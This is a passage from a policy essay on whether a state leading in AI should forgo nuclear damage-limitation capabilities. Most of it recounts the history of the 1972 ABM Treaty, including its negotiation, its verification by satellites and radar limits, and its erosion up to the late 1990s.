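For this to work, each state must be able to see what its rivals are doing and reach their projects in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security at AI laboratories would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let in rival governments. Better AI could upset that balance. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that large numbers of AI systems might find and fix software flaws until even a government could no longer break in. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes,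 which would be far more dangerous to carry out than cyberattacks.

Mueller notes another weakness of covert sabotage. A government that can't tell who damaged its computers can't credibly threaten to punish the attacker, so it may have trouble deterring repeated attacks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) modeled the race as several different games and found that risks that build up over time, such as misuse or proliferation, could create conditions for states to cooperate instead.

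A leading state that forgoes interceptors or tracking satellites might still face sabotage, because a rival would target the AI that could design them. For the threat to end, the rival would also have to believe that the leader would not use its AI to build them later.

Some writers want to avoid relying on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) concentrates on resilience and recommends that the United States prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons whether or not it wins the race. Such preparations would help a state that forwent a disarming capability and then discovered that its rival had not.

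### Reasons to keep the capability

The simplest reason to want damage limitation is that deterrence might fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nuclear war would kill 50 million people in the leading state without damage limitation and 5 million with it. If the annual chance of war is 0.1% without the capability and 1% with it, an average of 50,000 people a year would die either way. The capability therefore saves lives on average only if it makes war less than ten times as likely. A capability that only halved the deaths would save lives on average only if it made war less than twice as likely.

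Nobody knows the true factor, and the calculation leaves out everyone killed in the rival state. But it does show that a mediocre system may be the worst choice, because such a system could frighten a rival almost as much as a good one while saving far fewer people.

The leading state may also want these capabilities to protect its allies. The United States threatens to use nuclear weapons, if necessary, to defend NATO members, Japan and South Korea. Those allies have long wondered whether an American president would sacrifice Boston to save Berlin. If the United States could destroy most of an attacker's missiles, it would risk less by defending its allies, and its threat would be easier to believe. Preble and Ruiz acknowledge this problem but don't resolve it, because their argument against superiority covers only deterring attacks on a state's own territory.

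Some strategists also expect nuclear superiority to bring bargaining power. They reason that a state which would suffer less in a nuclear war can run greater risks in a crisis, so its opponent will back down. Matthew Kroenig defends superiority in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). Preble and Ruiz examined four confrontations that supporters cite: the Cuban Missile Crisis (1962), the Sino-Soviet border conflict (1969), the Arab-Israeli war (1973) and the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan (1999). They concluded that leaders had found superiority irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst.

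In 1962 the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, yet it secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey. In 1948 it was the only state with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union still blockaded Berlin for almost a year. These cases count against the idea that a larger arsenal reliably wins disputes. They are weaker evidence about a state confident that it could disarm its opponent, because no president has been in that position in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival.

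A leading state may also want defenses against countries with smaller arsenals. The United States might accept that Russia and China can retaliate but still want to stop a few North Korean missiles. The same interceptors could threaten China's second strike, but if the United States forwent all missile defense to reassure China, it would give up its protection against North Korea.

The rival might build a disarming capability itself. This gives the leader a strong reason to continue research, so that it understands the threat and can protect its own forces, but a weaker reason to deploy the same weapons. Quieter submarines and better decoys would make American submarines harder to find, but satellites that find Chinese submarines would not. The leader could try to destroy the rival's weapons before the rival used them, but then each side would have a reason to strike first.

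### Whether Beijing would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants limits on AI because it "intends to cheat". Their article, from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that American law would force American companies to comply while the Chinese Communist Party ignored the rules. They also say China would gain from slowing everyone else because it is behind in advanced models and chips. They recommend that the United States deny China the technology and move as fast as possible.

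They cite Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet Union's poor record on arms treaties, and China's conduct under trade agreements as evidence. These cases show that governments sometimes cheat, but not what China intends to do about a future AI treaty. Their point about incentives is stronger, since a state that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader. Their point about verification is also stronger, because the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector counting equipment would not notice the difference.

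Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, agree that verification problems make traditional arms control a poor fit for AI, because inspectors would have to look deep into military and economic secrets. They propose instead a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for instance through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies might join to keep access to profitable markets. The cartel would still depend on members not hiding military work inside civilian systems.

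Patell and Guest instead regard restraint as something the United States might choose for its own safety, which would make sense even without an equal Chinese concession. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is also weaker against limits on large hardware. A government could reject any treaty on AI models and still decide not to put thousands of interceptors into orbit, where others could count them. The risk of cheating remains serious for submarine-tracking software, which a state could develop and store in secret.

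### Vulnerability to China

The United States has never clearly said whether it accepts mutual vulnerability with China. In a 2016 article, Glaser and Fetter reported Chinese suspicion of this silence and concluded that Washington should forgo a damage-limitation capability against China. They thought China could probably keep enough weapons safe to defeat the effort. They also thought the attempt would add little to America's ability to protect its allies, while increasing pressure to escalate in a crisis and worsening relations with Beijing.

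Kroenig, one of their critics, thinks superiority is worth the effort. Lieber and Press also consider it rational to compete over second-strike forces, as do Green and Long. According to Preble and Ruiz, Lieber and Press acknowledged in 2006 that a rival afraid of an American first strike might act rashly and cause the war that superiority was supposed to prevent. By 2020, Preble and Ruiz write, they put more weight on the benefits of competing.

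A large AI lead would weaken Glaser and Fetter's claim that damage limitation is impractical. But it would strengthen their warning about escalation, because a Chinese government that really might lose its deterrent would have more reason to fire early. Better technology raises both the number of lives the capability might save and the danger of trying to acquire it, so it doesn't settle the question in favor of their critics.

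China's nuclear buildup also leaves open whether the United States should accept vulnerability. Supporters of acceptance can argue that American ambiguity encouraged China to build its new silos, while critics can argue that China would have built them anyway and treated acceptance as weakness. Neither claim has been tested, because Washington never clearly accepted vulnerability.

Publicly accepting vulnerability is also different from forgoing a capability. An American president could acknowledge that China can retaliate while the military kept developing systems to prevent retaliation. Or the United States could decide not to build those systems and say nothing, which might reassure Chinese planners more and alarm Japan less.

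### American policy in 2025 and 2026

In official statements, the United States favors keeping its lead in AI and doesn't promise to leave China's deterrent intact. Dodge and Hochberg count only two mentions of China in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*. According to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, the National Security Strategy of November 2025 says that AI "will decide the future of military power". In September 2026 Trump insisted that the United States was leading China in AI and would stay ahead.

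The 2026 National Defense Strategy is more conciliatory. Dodge and Hochberg quote its claim that a "decent peace" is possible on terms that favor Americans but that China "can also accept and live under". They think the claim is empty because China's leaders will decide for themselves whether to accept such a peace. The phrase is compatible with leaving China able to retaliate, but it does not commit the United States to forgo anything.

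U.S. spending and weapons programs suggest that the country may not accept vulnerability to nuclear attack. Besides pursuing Golden Dome, the United States is spending about $1.7 trillion on modernizing its nuclear forces. Preble and Ruiz consider these programs, together with the lack of serious arms control, consistent with a bid for *escalation dominance*, the ability to prevail at every level of a conflict. Much of the modernization replaces aging weapons, and the United States would need to replace them even if it wanted only a secure second strike. Golden Dome is harder to reconcile with accepting vulnerability, because its stated purpose includes stopping Russian and Chinese missiles.

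## How the 1972 ABM Treaty limited missile defense

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against each other's long-range missiles. The treaty lasted 30 years and is the clearest case of two rivals forgoing a capability that could help neutralize a second strike. Its rules were detailed, and each side could use satellites to check compliance with the most important ones. But historians disagree about whether the two governments meant to accept mutual vulnerability, and the treaty left both sides free to improve weapons that could destroy missiles before launch.

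### From Nike Zeus to Safeguard

Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, repeatedly refused the Army's requests to deploy an interceptor called Nike Zeus. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) gives three reasons. McNamara thought early interceptors would soon be obsolete. Analysis also suggested that the same money would save more American lives if spent on civil defense or on getting American missiles past Soviet defenses. Finally, he feared a race between offense and defense. If a defense can stop half of all incoming warheads, for instance, a rival with 1,000 warheads can still get 1,000 through by building another 1,000.

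President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, and McNamara tried to persuade Kosygin that both countries should limit their defenses. Kosygin refused because he thought that defenses saved lives and that offensive missiles were the real problem. His objection is appealing because an interceptor by itself kills no one, but McNamara's argument depends on how the other side responds to the defenses.

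McNamara soon had to compromise at home. Johnson feared that Republicans would accuse him in the 1968 election of allowing an "ABM gap," so he pushed for deployment. China had just tested its first hydrogen bomb, which gave McNamara a reason to support a small system. In September 1967 he endorsed a defense against China while still arguing that one against the Soviet Union would be futile and provoke a Soviet response.

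The resulting system, Sentinel, was to have 15 sites, ten of them in major urban areas. Critics called the sites "megaton magnets", warning that they would attract Soviet warheads. Others feared that the nuclear warheads on the interceptors might explode by accident. The Nixon administration halted Sentinel in February 1969 and replaced it a month later with Safeguard, which used much the same technology. Safeguard was to have up to 12 sites, and the first two would protect missile silos in North Dakota and Montana.

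Safeguard's supporters did not agree on its purpose. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Nixon that one group wanted to protect the American deterrent and thought a bigger defense of cities would start a costly arms race. The other saw Safeguard as a first step toward damage limitation against the Soviet Union. Minutes of the National Security Council (1969) record David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, saying there was "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead".

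In March 1969 one of Nixon's advisers estimated that the Safeguard plan would lose in the Senate 58 to 42. After months of lobbying, the Senate split 50–50 in the key vote on August 6, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favor of Safeguard.

### The bargaining over sites

The superpowers had agreed in July 1968 to hold talks on strategic weapons, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the next month prevented them, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. The SALT talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) describes the declassified American records of the negotiations.

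In April 1970 the United States proposed that each country defend only its capital, and the Soviet Union accepted. The Soviets were already building a defense around Moscow, while the United States had not started one around Washington. Burr suspects that Nixon and Kissinger had expected a refusal, which would have helped them persuade Congress to fund Safeguard.

The administration then spent almost two years seeking better terms than it had itself offered. In March 1971 its negotiators proposed four American sites and one Soviet site, which the Soviets thought absurd. They later proposed three sites to one, and then two to one. In August 1971 Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He wanted to keep asking for them because the administration had already asked Congress for the money and because they put pressure on Moscow.

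The compromise took shape in April 1972, when one American and two Soviet negotiators talked on a flight back from a skiing trip in Lapland. Each country would have one site to defend its capital and one to defend a missile field. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, offered Kissinger these terms a few days later. Brezhnev and Nixon signed the treaty in Moscow on May 26.

Neither country built its second site. In 1974 they signed the *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, which reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow, and the United States kept the Safeguard site near Grand Forks, North Dakota.

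### What the treaty prohibited

In Article I, the treaty's central rule, each country promised not to deploy a defense of its whole territory and "not to provide a base for such a defense". The second promise was meant to prevent *breakout*, a quick move from compliance with a limit to a usable forbidden capability. Without it, a country could build the parts of a national defense that take longest, then leave the treaty and finish the rest before its rival could respond.

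The table draws on the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* and *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), which contains the interpretations the two delegations initialed the day the treaty was signed.

| Provision | Limit | Route to breakout it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Article I | No national defense and no base for one | Building the slowest parts first and adding interceptors later |
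| Article II | Parts in storage, testing or construction count as well as working ones | Stockpiling a system and calling it inactive |
| Article III | Two sites (one after 1974), each with at most 100 interceptors and 100 launchers | Enlarging a legal site until it protected much of the country |
| Agreed Statement C | At least 1,300 kilometers between the two sites | Joining them into one regional defense |
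| Article IV | At most 15 launchers in total at test ranges | Disguising an extra site as a test range |
| Article V(1) | No sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based systems | Moving defenses quickly to wherever they were needed |
| Article V(2) and Agreed Statement E | No launchers that fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, and no interceptors with several guided warheads | Making 100 launchers do the work of several hundred |
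| Article VI(a) | No giving other missiles or radars the ability to stop long-range missiles | Upgrading a large network of air defenses |
| Article VI(b) | New early-warning radars only on the country's edge, facing outward | Using a warning radar to direct interceptors over the interior |
| Agreed Statement F | No other large phased-array radars, with some exceptions | Building missile defense radars under another name |
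| Article IX | No transfers to other states and no deployment abroad | Building the defense through an ally or on its soil |
| Agreed Statement D | New technologies require discussion and agreement | Replacing interceptors or radars with something the treaty did not name |

Article V banned developing, testing, or deploying the mobile and space-based systems. The treaty allowed development and testing of fixed land-based systems at agreed test ranges, and it did not restrict research on either kind. In the terms of the previous section, the two countries agreed not to build some defenses and not to deploy others.

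Applying Article VI(a) required a way to tell an air-defense missile from a missile interceptor. The American delegation suggested judging a missile by its tests. The United States would count it as an interceptor if it climbed far higher than any aircraft it might have to hit, or if it flew against a target that followed the path of a long-range ballistic missile. This American statement was unilateral, so it did not bind the Soviet Union, but it gave American analysts criteria they could check by observation.

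Limits on future technology were harder to negotiate. Some American officials wanted to keep the option of laser weapons, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any restriction on them. The Soviet negotiator Aleksandr Shchukin objected that a serious treaty could not prohibit "something unknown". But Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, worried that if the treaty named only interceptors, launchers and radars, either country could get around it by inventing something else.

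Article II of the treaty defined an ABM system by its function, as a system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Raymond Garthoff, an American negotiator, proposed the word "currently" so that the definition would also cover whatever replaced those components. Agreed Statement D added that if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, the two countries would have to discuss and agree on specific limits. The Department of State (1972) told Nixon that neither country could deploy such a system until they did.

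Nixon had told the American delegation to seek a ban on futuristic weapons at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile launchers, but to protect research and development on fixed land-based lasers. He also told the delegates not to discuss future systems in detail, so that the Soviets would not learn how interested the United States was in them.

The treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, in which the two governments could raise suspicions and explain ambiguous activities. The commission could not impose sanctions, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out. Either country could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its "supreme interests". It had to explain those events and give six months' notice, but did not need anyone else's consent.

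### Why radars made the limit checkable

Missile defenses in the 1970s depended on large radars to find and track incoming warheads and guide interceptors toward them. The best kind was the *phased-array radar*, which steers its beam electronically and can track many objects at once. A country might secretly produce hundreds of interceptors, which are small enough to store in warehouses, but they would be of little use without the radars to guide them.

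Congress approved the Grand Forks site in 1969, and it became fully operational in September 1975. The radars alone may have taken less time, but a national defense would have needed many such sites. In early 1970 the Pentagon expected that finishing all 12 Safeguard sites would take until October 1977, even if Congress funded them. A rival that noticed construction early would have years to add warheads or decoys, far longer than the six months' notice the treaty required for withdrawal.

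To check compliance, the two countries relied on *national technical means*, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors that it can use without sending inspectors into the other country. Article XII prohibited interfering with these systems or deliberately hiding forbidden activities from them. Satellite photographs could show where a large radar was under construction and which way it faced, which made the rule about early-warning radars simple to apply. A radar on the coast that faces out to sea can warn of an attack but is badly placed to guide interceptors over cities inland.

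The negotiators also set a limit on size. They measured a radar's "potential" by multiplying its average power in watts by the area of its antenna in square meters:

potential = average power × antenna area ≤ 3,000,000

The limit for radars was 3 million watt-square meters, calculated by multiplying average power by antenna area. A radar with an antenna of 300 square meters and an average power of 10,000 watts would be exactly at the limit. The figure came from the smaller of the two large radars under construction at Grand Forks. In the last weeks of the talks, the Soviets tried to raise it to 50 million, but they gave way shortly before the summit.

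A limit on radar size is useful because it applies whatever the owner says the radar is for. American negotiators worried that a country could build powerful radars for air defense or air traffic control and later use them against missiles. But the agreed statement made exceptions for radars that track objects in space or help verify treaties. Photographs can't show whether a radar serves one of these purposes, and this uncertainty later contributed to the treaty's most serious compliance dispute.

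Dependence on large radars also made the defenses vulnerable. Each Safeguard site had only one Missile Site Radar, which guided the interceptors. Nixon's science advisers warned that a first wave of Soviet warheads could destroy a few of these radars and leave much of the American missile force undefended. The treaty was therefore easiest to verify for defenses that probably would not have worked well against a large attack. A defense with hundreds of small sensors might have been harder both to destroy and to monitor.

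### Did the two sides accept vulnerability?

The preamble of the 1972 ABM Treaty mentions slowing the arms race and reducing the risk of nuclear war, and no article mentions vulnerability or retaliation. In the traditional account, however, the superpowers realized that defenses would make both of them less safe and deliberately left themselves open to retaliation. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) attributes this view of the 1972 agreements to the strategist Thomas Schelling. An introduction that the Federation of American Scientists prints above the treaty similarly claims that each country "leaves unchallenged the penetration capability" of the other's retaliatory missiles, but that phrase is not in the treaty.

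Some of the negotiating records support the traditional view. In late 1971 the Soviets proposed that the treaty explicitly rule out a defense of the whole country, and Smith reported to Kissinger that this was evidence Moscow accepted the "theory of mutual deterrence". In May 1972 Smith's delegation said that later talks should reduce threats to the survival of both countries' retaliatory forces. In June Kissinger told members of Congress that the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". McNamara had made essentially the same argument to Kosygin five years earlier without persuading him.

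In May 1969, however, Kissinger had privately advised Nixon that banning missile defenses was "probably not in our interest" because a ban would improve the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He suspected that the amount of damage the Soviets could do would affect a president's resolve in a crisis. This argument for damage limitation is hard to reconcile with a belief that the United States should want a secure Soviet deterrent.

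James Cameron argues that domestic politics did more than strategic theory to change the policy. The Vietnam War had turned much of Congress and the public against new weapons, and the Safeguard vote showed how hard it would be to build more while the Soviet arsenal was growing. Nixon considered the agreements the best deal available, though he privately shared many of his critics' doubts about them. LSE's *The Double Game*, a summary of Cameron's book of the same name, adds that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon all used the language of strategy to hide their real beliefs. According to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a book chapter on the Pentagon's negotiator, Paul Nitze, Nixon and Kissinger cared less about the details than about getting a deal before the 1972 campaign.

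The historian John Maurer, who wrote *Competitive Arms Control* about these talks, emphasizes what the United States hoped to gain. As Cameron summarizes his argument, the agreements capped Soviet offensive forces, calmed opposition to nuclear weapons at home and moved the competition into technology, where the United States was stronger. Brendan Green, who wrote with Austin Long on the hunt for Soviet submarines and later published *The Revolution That Failed*, also sees the period as a continued rivalry. Cameron reports that Green and Long found some American officials hoped to use new weapons to limit damage in a nuclear war, while others thought a technological lead would impress allies and opponents even if it made little military difference.

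Safeguard's poor prospects help explain why the United States could accept the limit. In early 1971, two of Kissinger's staff reported that under the worst attack they expected in 1979, only about ten more missiles would survive with four Safeguard sites than with no defense. Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, had already warned that the system would meet its technical specifications but contribute very little to its military missions. Congress voted to close the Grand Forks site almost as soon as it was fully operational, although the treaty allowed the United States to keep it. By then the program had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

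Soviet motives are harder to judge from American records. In August 1970 the CIA thought Moscow had reduced its own missile defense plans, probably because it recognized that a large enough attack could overwhelm or exhaust the defense. When the Soviets proposed the ban on nationwide missile defense, American negotiators suspected that a broad promise might be a way to avoid specific limits on radars and future technology. The Soviets eventually accepted those limits too, which suggests the proposal was more than a tactic.

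For Nixon and Kissinger, the evidence fits Cameron's account better than the traditional one. But Smith and several State Department officials did want to prevent a race in defenses, and they wrote much of that reasoning into the treaty. A government can therefore forgo a capability even when its officials disagree about why. But if it does so mainly because the technology works badly or the legislature won't fund it, a rival has reason to wonder what will happen once either changes.

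### The weapons the treaty left free

Along with the treaty, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The United States had 1,054 on land, and the Soviet Union had about 1,618 in service or under construction. The agreement also capped missiles on submarines, but it did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The State Department noted that the United States could still convert its launchers for two new multiple-warhead missiles, Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon.

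The Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 of these separately aimed warheads when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977. That was enough to aim almost two at every Soviet launcher on land, whereas a single warhead on each American land-based missile would not have covered them all. Many of the new warheads were on submarines and not yet accurate enough to destroy silos, so the force could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. But neither agreement limited accuracy, and the administration abandoned its assurance about accuracy less than two years after the signing.

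The treaty removed much of the original reason for multiple warheads, which was to get past Soviet missile defenses. Even 100 perfect interceptors around Moscow could have stopped only about 3% of the 3,200 American warheads. The United States deployed multiple warheads anyway. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird insisted on improving American weapons in return for supporting the agreements, and the administration thought a lead in warheads would reassure allies who worried that the Soviets had more launchers.

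Some American agencies had wanted to ban multiple warheads in 1969, but Kissinger argued that a ban would leave the United States with too few warheads to retaliate after a Soviet attack. The two countries exchanged proposals in 1970. The American proposal would have required inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow was sure to reject. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but not testing, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up with American technology. Verification was difficult because satellite images could show silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. The United States was also ahead in the technology and had little wish to stop.

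In the calculation from the first section, the treaty protected the share of surviving warheads that would reach their targets, but it did not protect warheads from being destroyed before launch. Suppose a rival has 1,000 warheads and half would survive a first strike. With no missile defense, 500 would reach their targets. If better counterforce weapons cut survival to 10%, only 100 would, even though both countries had kept the treaty. A defense that stopped 80% of those would cut the number to 20, so the treaty would still make a large difference, but the rival would have lost four-fifths of its retaliation to weapons the treaty did not cover.

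Critics also say the treaty failed by its supporters' own standard. Proceedings published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) include the argument that supporters promised the Senate that American restraint on defense would end further Soviet missile deployments. The Soviet Union kept building missiles. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expected one limit to end the arms race, but the United States was adding thousands of warheads at the same time. Soviet planners had to respond to the whole American force, so their behavior shows little about what they would have done if the United States had also restrained its offensive weapons.

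The American delegation recognized that limiting missile defense was not enough. On May 9, 1972, it formally warned that the United States might have grounds to withdraw if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. A leading state that forwent only missile defense today would still leave its rival worried that its missile trucks, silos and submarines were vulnerable to attack. It could reassure the rival more by also limiting the weapons and sensors that threaten those forces, but most of these would be much harder to check by satellite than large radars were.

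## How the ABM Treaty eroded and ended in 2002

In the 1980s the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the ABM Treaty to allow weapons in space, and the Soviet Union built a large radar where the treaty prohibited one. The treaty survived both disputes and the collapse of the Soviet Union. President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002, when Russia was too weak to respond in a way that would do the United States much harm. His administration said the treaty was obsolete because smaller states and terrorists had become the main threat. If Russia's weakness was the more important reason, a state with a large lead in AI might also abandon a limit because its rivals could do little in response.

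### The "broad interpretation" of 1985

In March 1983 President Reagan called for defenses that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. Article V of the ABM Treaty banned developing or testing space-based defenses, so SDI scientists could do research but not test a working weapon in space.

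On October 6, 1985, Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed tests of missile defenses that used new technology, such as lasers in orbit. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, developed the argument, which depended on the treaty's definition of an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On the traditional reading, this list only gave examples, so a laser in orbit was an ABM system and Article V prohibited testing it. On Sofaer's reading, the list was complete, so only Agreed Statement D applied to the laser. That statement required the two countries to agree on limits before deployment but did not mention testing. Raymond Garthoff had proposed the word "currently" in 1971 to prevent this kind of gap in the treaty's coverage of new technology.

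The Soviet Union and many European members of NATO objected. Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty, complained that the new reading would gut it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. Reagan compromised within days. In *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program*, a White House directive of October 11, 1985, he called the broader reading "fully justified" but kept SDI within the traditional one, and acknowledged that this would make the program slower and more expensive. In a memorandum that the State Department later published, Paul Nitze, one of his arms control advisers, had pointed out that the traditional reading allowed all the research and testing planned over the next five years, at a cost of $26 billion. Nitze also wanted to preserve the American case against a Soviet radar.

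The traditional reading restricted testing. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger complained in 1987 that engineers had turned one planned interception, Delta 181, into a deliberate miss, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. He called the broad reading the "legally correct interpretation" and, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*, pressed Reagan to adopt it and deploy the first phase of SDI as soon as possible.

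Opposition in the Senate came mainly from Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee. In March 1987 he reported that he had found no statement in the 1972 ratification record that explicitly supported the broad reading. Senator Pete Wilson, a Republican, replied that the secret negotiating record differed from the ratification record. He said American negotiators had sought a ban on testing new technologies and failed to get one, but had told the Senate they had succeeded. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*, Nunn said that if Wilson was right, the Senate had ratified a different contract from the one the superpowers had made. Nunn's research was strong evidence of what senators thought they had approved, but it could not show what the Soviet Union had agreed to.

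Congress funded the tests, so it could limit them without settling that question. In September 1987 the Senate voted 58 to 38 to prohibit tests that violated the traditional reading. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes to Limit Testing of ‘Star Wars’ System* reports that the Senate bill also provided $4.5 billion for SDI, less than the $5.7 billion Reagan had requested, and that Nunn threatened deeper cuts if Reagan vetoed the restriction. Under the compromise that became law, the administration could spend money only on tests it had already planned, all of which fit the traditional reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993.

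The Soviet Union was also willing to make concessions in return for American restraint. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, but offered to share the defenses once they were built.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites photographed a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Article VI(b) of the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 750 kilometers from the nearest border, the one with Mongolia, and faced across 4,000 kilometers of Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have made it legal.

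Soviet officials knew that the radar violated the treaty. Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's staff, conceded this in an internal note of December 1986, explaining that the antenna faced inland. He also wrote in the note, which George Washington University has published, that the radar was meant to cover the northeastern direction, from which missiles might come. The Soviet Union was therefore probably trying to fill a gap in its early-warning network, not starting a nationwide defense as some Americans feared. It still violated the treaty and tried to disguise the violation.

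At a review of the treaty in August 1988, the United States said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union tore down the radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reports that Washington also threatened to declare a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty. The Soviet delegation would correct the violation only in return for concessions the American delegation called unacceptable. Moscow also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by putting a large new radar into service at Thule, Greenland.

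In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had "directly and openly violated" the treaty and that Moscow would dismantle the radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that he seemed to blame the military for misleading civilian leaders, who had needed time to learn the whole truth. Katayev had written his note almost three years earlier, so the truth had been available in the Communist Party's own offices for most of that time.

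Satellites detected the violation well before the radar was usable, but the United States needed six years to get it corrected. The delay was tolerable because one unfinished radar could not stop American missiles. Software that tracked submarines would leave much less time to respond, since the violator could use it as soon as it worked.

### The agreements of 1997

The treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles but not *theater* defenses, which target shorter-range ones, and it never precisely defined the boundary between the two. This became a problem after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had fired dozens of Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot missiles had limited success against them. The United States was already developing better theater interceptors, and the war increased interest in them. Russia feared that the United States might use these interceptors against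 its long-range missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*.

In September 1997 the two governments signed "demarcation" agreements that drew the boundary by speed:

| Interceptor's top speed | Limit on test targets | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 km/s | No faster than 5 km/s and no range above 3,500 km | Otherwise free to deploy |
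| Above 3 km/s | The same | No basing in space; each country judges its own compliance |

Warheads from intercontinental missiles travel at about 7 kilometers a second, so the rule would have kept both countries from testing a theater interceptor against a realistic one. A rival can observe the speed of a test target much more easily than the quality of an interceptor's software. But an interceptor might be able to hit a faster target even if its owner had never tested it against one. To reduce suspicion, the countries also agreed to exchange information about their theater defenses every year and to give ten days' notice of tests against ballistic missile targets.

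By this time the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's two original parties, no longer existed. It had left early-warning radars in Ukraine, Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, and its interceptor test range in Kazakhstan. Another agreement signed in 1997 named Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as its joint successors under the treaty and limited the four to a single missile defense site between them. American opponents saw the Soviet collapse as a way out of the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements* argued that the treaty had legally expired in 1991 and that President Clinton was trying to revive it.

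Russia's attitude toward the treaty had also changed several times, although Moscow called it "the cornerstone of strategic stability" and claimed never to have wavered (Podvig 2000, *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*). In January 1992, for example, President Boris Yeltsin proposed that Russia and the United States build a global missile defense together.

None of the 1997 agreements took effect. Clinton promised to send the demarcation and succession agreements to the Senate once the Russian parliament had approved START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Russia approved START II and the 1997 agreements in the spring of 2000, but Clinton never submitted the agreements to the Senate. He would have needed a two-thirds vote, and many Republican senators wanted to end the ABM Treaty. The 1997 package also extended START II's deadlines, so without the package START II could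 not take effect either.

START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. An attacker that aims two warheads at each silo destroys five warheads for each one it uses if the missile inside carries ten, but only one for every two it uses if the missile carries a single warhead. START II would therefore have given both countries less to gain from striking first, without restricting accuracy or defenses.

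### New missile threats

In 1995 American intelligence agencies estimated that for the next 15 years only the established nuclear powers would have missiles that could reach the contiguous United States. Republicans in Congress distrusted the estimate, and Congress set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defense, to review the threat. In July 1998 its nine members concluded unanimously that North Korea or Iran could build such a missile within about five years of deciding to, and that the United States might not know when they had decided. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The last stage failed, but the launch surprised American analysts and made the commission's warning much more persuasive.

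The 1995 estimate was right about the next 15 years, since North Korea did not test a missile with intercontinental range until 2017. The commission had not predicted a date, however, and it was right that North Korea wanted such a missile and could build one.

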